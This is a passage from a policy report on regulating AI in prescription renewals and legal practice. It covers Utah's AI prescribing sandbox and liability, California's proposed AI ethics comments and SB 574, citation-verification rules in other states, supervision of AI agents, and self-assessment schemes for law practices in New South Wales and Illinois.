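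Two more companies have permission but had not started by early October. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, two of the state's main hospital systems, have also joined the effort. If that eventually gives the AI systems access to hospital records, it would fill much of the gap described in the May memo, but it would not by itself make either hospital system responsible for the prescriptions.

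### Who pays for a harmful renewal

If the AI renews apixaban for a woman whose kidneys have deteriorated since her last blood test, and she has a serious bleed, she could sue Doctronic. She would probably have to show that a careful clinician would have asked for a new test. The system logs each decision, which may give her better evidence than a busy doctor's memory of a refill. She could also sue the named doctor, who is protected only from discipline, and possibly the pharmacist if there was an obvious warning sign. The state faces little risk because Doctronic agreed to cover any claims against the two agencies.

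Doctronic's terms of service would have made her claim harder. According to the May memo, one clause said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For someone paying $4 per renewal, the cap would have been $200. Courts often refuse to enforce such waivers for medical care, but the waivers can discourage people from suing. The office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. It says companies in the sandbox may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

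Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI system, and that policy could pay her, but the insurer's name and the policy limit do not seem to be public. The signed agreement has no insurance clause and requires only that the company have enough "financial resources", without specifying an amount. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that before enrolling a patient, every participant must either have insurance that explicitly covers AI-related clinical risks or self-insure.

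A company that self-insures pays claims from its own money. A large hospital can do this safely, but a start-up may have Shavell's judgment-proof problem. If Doctronic's policy covers only claims made while the policy is in force, as malpractice policies usually do, a patient who sues after the company has closed may also find that nobody can pay.

### What patients lose and gain

The table compares a Doctronic renewal in the third phase with three familiar ways to renew a prescription. It describes typical arrangements, but these vary a good deal.

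| | AI renewal, third phase | Solo doctor | Telehealth company | Hospital clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides before the order is sent | Only if the AI escalates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information about the patient | Prescription history and patient's answers; records if the patient shares them | Own notes and examinations | Often little beyond the patient's answers | Hospital records |
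| Check on competence | State tests the AI before and during the trial | Licence only | Licence and company's checks | Licence, credentialing and privileging |
| Routine review of decisions | 5–10% a month, with reports to the state | None | Depends on the company | Peer review, often after bad outcomes |
| Licence at risk | Little risk for a doctor who is only named | Doctor's | Doctor's | Doctor's |
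| Who can pay | Company or its insurer | Doctor or insurer | Doctor, company or insurers | Hospital, doctor or insurers |

A patient who uses the AI instead of a solo doctor gives up a clinician who may know them and whose licence is at risk if the decision is wrong. In return, the AI asks every question each time, and a regulator receives monthly figures on its work, which solo doctors don't have to supply. Patients of a telehealth company give up less, because its doctors often lack their records too, while hospital patients give up the most.

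Pharmacists remain a check in all four cases. Doctronic must label its renewals as coming from an AI, and a worried pharmacist can send one to the company's doctors. A pharmacist who sees the patient in person may also notice things the AI can't, such as confusion or high blood pressure. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) points out that this check depends on pharmacists recognising which prescriptions came from the AI. Pharmacists are also busy, and the label could just as easily reassure them if they assume that a state-approved system has already checked for interactions.

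### Medical boards and federal law

A 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, holds doctors responsible for their use of AI tools and accountable for any harm. A doctor who follows the AI's advice should be able to explain why it met the standard of care, and one who departs from it should record the reason. The American Bar Association takes a similar view of lawyers who use AI.

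Doctronic's proposal cites the same policy to support cooperation between regulators and companies. But the policy assumes that a doctor considers the AI's advice and then decides. In the third phase of Utah's trial, usually no doctor does this, and there is only a named prescriber whom the Division has agreed not to discipline. Under the federation's rule, the company is therefore the only party that can be held responsible for an ordinary renewal, and it has no medical licence.

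Federal law may be a bigger obstacle. It requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug, and a state sandbox can't waive that. Utah addresses this by putting a licensed doctor's name on each order. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the question has little practical effect for now, though a future administration could take a different view.

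Two bills in Congress would change the federal position. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner if a state authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The SANDBOX Act, from Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, would let companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules, much as Utah waives state ones. Both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

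Schweikert's bill would remove the need for a named doctor. The FDA would examine the software before it reached patients, probably in more depth than a review of 250 cases allows. But the bill does not assign responsibility for a bad prescription or require the company to carry insurance.

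## How courts and bar regulators have changed lawyers' duties

Courts and bar regulators have mostly given more duties to the lawyer whose name is on an AI-produced document. Utah, by contrast, has promised not to discipline a doctor who only lends their name to an AI system's prescription.

California has done the most. In August 2025 the state's supreme court directed the State Bar, which regulates lawyers there, to consider adding its guidance on generative AI to the comments on the Rules of Professional Conduct. The State Bar's ethics committee approved a first draft in March 2026 and took comments on it until May 4. The State Bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises that draft. The committee revised the draft in June and took comments until August 6. A third comment period runs until January 12, 2027, according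 to the State Bar's *Public Comment* page. The supreme court will make the final decision.

The legislature acted faster. On September 30, 2026, the governor signed SB 574, which covers lawyers' use of generative AI and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 574* (2026), cited as the reason a "steady stream of cases" in which lawyers and judges had relied carelessly on AI. The table compares the first two drafts of the comments with the statute, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026).

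| Subject | March draft | June draft | SB 574 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | Lawyer must independently review and verify it | Lawyer must exercise judgement over "all aspects" of using AI | Lawyer must take reasonable steps to verify it and correct errors |
| Citations in court papers | Lawyer must verify that they exist and are accurate | Same | A responsible attorney must personally verify each one |
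| Citations in advice and letters | Covered only if technology produced them | Lawyer must verify that they exist and are accurate | Covered only if AI produced them |
| Disclosing AI use | To the client, if the risk or effect is significant | Lawyer must keep considering whether to tell the client | To the court, for documents submitted to it |
| Firm policies on AI | Managers must make reasonable efforts to set them | Same | Not covered |

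### Duties on managers

The proposed comment to Rule 5.1 would add AI to the subjects on which managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to have policies and procedures. The comment to Rule 5.3 would add technology to the matters on which lawyers must instruct and supervise nonlawyer staff. The committee left both unchanged in June.

These comments would change little at a firm like Butler Snow, which already had a policy when one of its partners broke it. They could be more useful at firms that do not yet have a policy.

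A solo practitioner has no other lawyers to manage, but California's rules count a sole proprietor as a law firm, so she could read the comment on Rule 5.1 to mean that she should write an AI policy for herself. The policy might help her, as any checklist might, but no one else would notice if she ignored it.

It is also unclear how much a comment adds for anyone. LawSites (2026) described the proposals as writing AI duties into the enforceable rules. But under California's rules, a comment is not itself a basis for discipline, and *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations*, a post on the blog Indisputably, argues that the proposals create no new duties. A comment can still influence a case by helping a disciplinary judge decide what "reasonable efforts" required.

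The most useful change for a solo practitioner's clients is in the June comment to Rule 1.1, on competence. It would require a lawyer who cites legal authority to a client or another party to verify that the authority exists and that the citation is accurate. This would cover letters of advice and negotiations, which no judge reviews. The State Bar would still mostly depend on complaints to learn of violations.

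The June draft weakens the proposed duty to tell clients about AI. The March draft would have required lawyers to tell clients when the technology posed a significant risk or materially affected the scope or cost of the work. Under the June draft, lawyers would have to keep evaluating whether to tell clients, but it doesn't specify when they must. In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Morris (2026) asked the committee to specify when disclosure is required, using almost the same words the committee had just removed. Disclosure matters more when the lawyer works alone, because a client who knows that AI drafted the contract might ask who else has read it.

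### The missing rules on AI agents

The supreme court's letter to the State Bar included a specific request to consider "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out a chain of steps by themselves. Neither of the first two drafts mentions such systems.

Stephens (2026) argues in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that the omission leaves lawyers with two bad readings of the rules. Either they need to verify only the finished document and may miss errors the agent made along the way, or they must retrace every step and save no time by using it. The problem is real, though Stephens works for a company that sells services to lawyers and so has an interest in rules that make automation practical.

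Rules about verifying citations do not guard against omissions, whether the researcher is an agent or an associate. Suppose an agent reads 60 cases and cites 12 of them in a brief. At three minutes each, a lawyer can look up the 12 in 36 minutes and find any that do not exist. But she would not discover that the agent had misread the strongest case against her client and left it out. Checking all 60 would take three hours and still would not reveal a case the agent never found.

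Stephens was quoting the March wording, which required lawyers to verify "any output". The June wording uses "all aspects", which makes the strict reading more demanding. Morris proposes limiting verification to material aspects and matching review to the risk. He also thinks Rules 5.1 and 5.3 regulate the people who use AI but don't describe controls for a system that can act by itself. His examples include limits on what the system may access, human approval before it files or sends anything important, and regular monitoring.

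Morris would let individual lawyers rely on tools their firm has approved, unless they see warning signs, while managers stay responsible for investigating the vendor. This division is sensible for a firm with an AI committee, but a solo practitioner would have to investigate the vendor and approve the tool herself. Lenden Webb was in much the same position in Hill v. Workday, when he accepted a sales representative's assurance about a research tool.

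LawSites argues that the drafts cover agents implicitly, because a lawyer who lets an agent research and write a brief must still verify the result. The committee seems to agree, and it dealt with agents in a separate document, the 2026 Practical Guidance, which the State Bar's trustees approved in May. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, explain that the committee expects existing rules to be enough until AI raises issues they do not adequately address.

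Under the guidance, a lawyer may not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, or prepare and file court papers without "meaningful attorney supervision and review". The more freedom the system has, the more oversight the lawyer must provide. According to a footnote, the duty of competence requires lawyers to supervise "technological agents". Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require lawyers to supervise only other people, but every lawyer owes the duty of competence, so a solo practitioner who runs an agent overnight must supervise it.

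The guidance is not binding and does not define "meaningful". The court told the State Bar only to consider the subject, which the committee did, but the court may still ask for more. Any comment takes effect only if the court approves it.

### Duties on whoever signs

SB 574 prohibits any court paper from containing a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". The law firm Holland & Knight, quoted in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), points out that this applies to every citation, including those from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief. The associate in Cassata who blamed another lawyer's brief would have had no excuse under this rule.

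SB 574 changes more for firms than for solo practitioners. Under the older rules, a partner who signs a brief after a paralegal has checked the citations may have made a reasonable inquiry, but SB 574 requires a responsible attorney to check them. A careful solo practitioner already does this. The statute does not require a second lawyer to check them.

Two late changes lightened the duty. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) notes that the legislature replaced "the attorney responsible" with "an attorney responsible". An associate who shares responsibility for a filing can therefore probably do the checking for the partner. The legislature also dropped a requirement that the lawyer have read each authority. A lawyer could now argue that a database search is enough verification, though such a search would not reveal that the brief misdescribes a real case. Holland & Knight advises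 that reasonable verification of AI output may include confirming that a case supports the argument.

Enforcement has some gaps too. The citation rule is in a section of the civil procedure code that excludes discovery motions, the type of filing that led to sanctions in Johnson v. Dunn. The section also gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a paper without penalty, even when the judge finds the problem. Federal judges who act on their own under Rule 11 don't have to wait. The California approach encourages corrections, but a lawyer who skips the checks knows there will usually be a chance to fix the brief later. The State Bar could still discipline the lawyer under another part of the statute.

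The drafters also seem to have forgotten to update a cross-reference when they renumbered the section. The section bars courts from fining a represented client for a violation of "paragraph (2)", which used to cover unfounded legal arguments and now covers unverified citations. Read literally, it no longer protects clients from fines for their lawyers' unfounded legal arguments.

SB 574 could also help insurers deny malpractice claims, perhaps unintentionally. It requires lawyers who use generative AI to disclose this to the court for documents they submit. If the lawyer's malpractice policy has an AI exclusion and the client later sues over the brief, the insurer can use the disclosure as evidence that the exclusion applies. If the insurer then refuses to pay, a solo practitioner has no firm to pay the claim instead.

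Other states have written narrower rules. Florida's supreme court amended its court rules in late May 2026 to require verification in filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library. Texas would require signers to represent that their citations, quotations and descriptions of holdings are not fabricated, but Demir still described this rule as a proposal in autumn 2026. The Texas wording is better because it covers quotations and holdings, which AI systems also invent. However, a lawyer who overstates a real holding has arguably not fabricated it.

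In May 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in Dallas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Dozens of judges then issued their own orders. Some required lawyers to disclose any use of AI, while others required them only to certify that someone had checked the citations. A lawyer who appears before several judges has to keep track of these differences, and a solo practitioner has no staff to do it.

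In November 2023, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate for lawyers and people representing themselves. Lawyers who commented largely opposed it, many because existing rules already made them responsible for what they filed. In June 2024, the court decided not to adopt a special rule "at this time". It reminded lawyers to check their filings for accuracy and warned that using AI would not excuse a sanctionable offence.

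The Fifth Circuit has disciplined a lawyer without requiring a certificate, in Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, a 2026 case about invented authorities that the UNC Law Library mentions. A certificate might prevent some errors by reminding people to check their work when they sign. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing courts that require one with courts that do not. I expect the benefit would be largest among people who do not know that chatbots invent cases. Few lawyers can now plausibly claim not to know this, but many self-represented litigants can, so the Fifth Circuit's proposal might have helped them more than it helped lawyers. SB 574's citation rule, by contrast, refers only to attorneys.

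### Guidance for everyone

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 was the first national guidance on generative AI for American lawyers. It explained how the existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication, candour to courts, supervision and reasonable fees apply to AI, and created no new rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a particular kind of work may need to review its output less.

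The opinion assumed that a lawyer gives a program a request and receives a draft. Florida's bar is now considering an advisory opinion on AI agents, according to Robert (2026), *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. Under the proposal, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement, and lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program. A committee was due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December, with a final vote likely in the spring.

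The Florida proposal gives the example of an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar, which might involve reading her email, recording and transcribing meetings, notifying the people invited and drafting agendas. Each task has its own risks. A lawyer without a secretary would benefit most from such an agent, but she also has the fewest people to notice when it sends something to the wrong person. For her, a list of things an agent may never do is more useful than California's "meaningful supervision", because she can follow it without deciding how much supervision is enough. But flat prohibitions may become outdated. An agent that negotiates small debts competently, for example, might help some clients who cannot afford a lawyer.

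The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its governing body approved on October 31, is 96 pages long and includes separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work, recording conversations, and fees. A large firm can assign someone to turn it into a short internal policy. A solo practitioner will have to do that herself unless her bar association publishes a two-page version.

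### Regulating how a practice is run

The measures so far impose duties on lawyers, but enforcement mostly depends on someone reporting a failure. New South Wales, Australia, tried to prevent failures by improving how law practices worked.

From 2001, New South Wales allowed law practices to become companies and required those companies to have "appropriate management systems". The regulator, the Office of the Legal Services Commissioner, set ten objectives, including competent work, good communication, avoiding delay and supervising staff. Each practice rated itself against them and reported the result. Solo practitioners could incorporate, so the scheme covered some lawyers who worked alone.

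Christine Parker, Tahlia Gordon and Steve Mark evaluated the self-assessment requirement in 2010. They found that complaints per lawyer at several hundred incorporated practices fell by about two-thirds after the practices first assessed themselves. The Illinois Bar Journal's *Preventive Regulation* (2016) describes this as a fall in complaints against attorneys since the 1990s, which is too broad because the study covered only the practices that had to take part.

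There are reasons to doubt that the self-assessment caused the whole two-thirds fall. The regulator did not assign practices to the scheme at random. A practice that had just become a company may have been reorganising anyway, and some may have assessed themselves after an unusually bad year. Mark was also the commissioner who ran the scheme, and Gordon worked for him.

In the study, how well a practice said it had met the objectives made no difference to complaints. If good systems prevented complaints, practices that reported better systems should have had fewer. The ratings may have been too generous to mean much. Or lawyers may have benefited from spending a few hours thinking about how they worked, or from knowing that the regulator was paying attention. Either of the last two explanations would be good news for solo practitioners, who can do the thinking without a large firm's systems.

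Complaints are a poor measure of fabricated citations, however. According to the Illinois Bar Journal, most complaints in Illinois around that time concerned fees, poor relations with clients and failures to communicate. A lawyer can avoid many of these by returning calls promptly. If the New South Wales complaints were similar, the rate could have fallen by two-thirds without any improvement in lawyers' briefs or contracts.

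Illinois was the first American state to adopt a version of proactive management-based regulation. Since 2018, it has required lawyers in private practice without malpractice insurance to complete a four-hour online self-assessment every two years, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Illinois Supreme Court adopts 'proactive management-based regulation'*. The assessment covers ethics rules and business practices, and the regulator, the ARDC, then sends each lawyer a list of resources for any problems identified. The answers are confidential, so lawyers can admit weaknesses without giving the ARDC evidence against them.

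These lawyers are a sensible group to choose because no insurer asks them how they work and most are solo practitioners, whom Rule 5.1 does not cover. The New South Wales practices, by contrast, were insured, and Mark said insurers there had been "incredibly involved" in designing the scheme.

In 2025, 4,968 uninsured lawyers completed the full course, and more than 5,000 others chose to take at least one part of it, according to the Illinois ARDC's *2025 Annual Report Highlights*. The number who completed it was equal to about four-fifths of the roughly 6,200 lawyers in private practice who had no insurance that year. The course is due only every second year, so this is not a compliance rate, but it suggests that most of the lawyers who should take the course do.

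The ARDC does not seem to have published figures on whether lawyers who take the course are disciplined less often. Solo practitioners made up 61% of the lawyers sanctioned in 2015, before the course existed, and 60% in 2025. If the course had greatly improved the conduct of uninsured solos, the solo share should have fallen. But nearly two-thirds of solos have insurance and need not take the course, and Illinois mostly disciplines lawyers for dishonesty, which four hours of training on office management is unlikely to prevent.

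A small rise in insurance coverage may be a better sign. The share of the state's solo practitioners without malpractice cover fell from 41% in 2016 to 36.2% in 2025. Buying a policy exempts a lawyer from the course, and the course may persuade some lawyers that they need a policy. Other causes are possible, such as uninsured older lawyers retiring.

Colorado made its self-assessment voluntary. James Coyle, then the state's chief regulator of lawyers, worried that if it were mandatory, people would "go through the steps but not really use it". Regulators could reduce that risk by including a test of real work. The Illinois course could ask a lawyer to open every case cited in the last brief she filed and record how many exist and support her argument. She would then learn something about her own error rate that she could not learn from sanctions orders. If the ARDC published the totals without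 names, they would be the first figures on errors that no one else had caught in solo practitioners' work.

### Whether the existing duties are enough

The Fifth Circuit and California's ethics committee think existing duties largely suffice. They are right that courts have plenty of power to punish. In the cases described earlier, judges could use a rule or their inherent power to punish lawyers who cited invented cases. Another certificate or comment mostly repeats duties the signer already has.

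In August 2026, a New York City Bar Association committee called for a national framework on AI in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. A uniform rule would help firms with offices in many states. Stephens expects such firms to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would give California a good deal of influence over the rest of the country. A solo practitioner in one state would gain much less from uniformity, and Schneyer's proposal to discipline firms as well as individuals would not give her anyone to review her work.

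A duty on the companies that make AI tools would reach her, and would also reach self-represented litigants if it covered general chatbots. None of the measures described here imposes such a duty. Bar regulators have no authority over a company without a licence, so the duty would have to come from a legislature, or from a court that accepted an argument like Nippon's against OpenAI. California's legislature could have included duties for AI companies in SB 574, but it regulated only the people who use their products.

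AI vendors could owe lawyers some duty even if lawyers remain fully responsible for what they file. The usual objection, that lawyers would check less if they could blame the software, is a good reason to keep lawyers fully responsible, but it doesn't rule out a duty for vendors. California's guidance already expects a lawyer to understand an AI system's data sources, limitations and material risks before using it, and to reassess them as the system changes. A solo practitioner has to get most of this information from the vendor, but neither the guidance nor SB 574 requires the vendor to publish an error rate.
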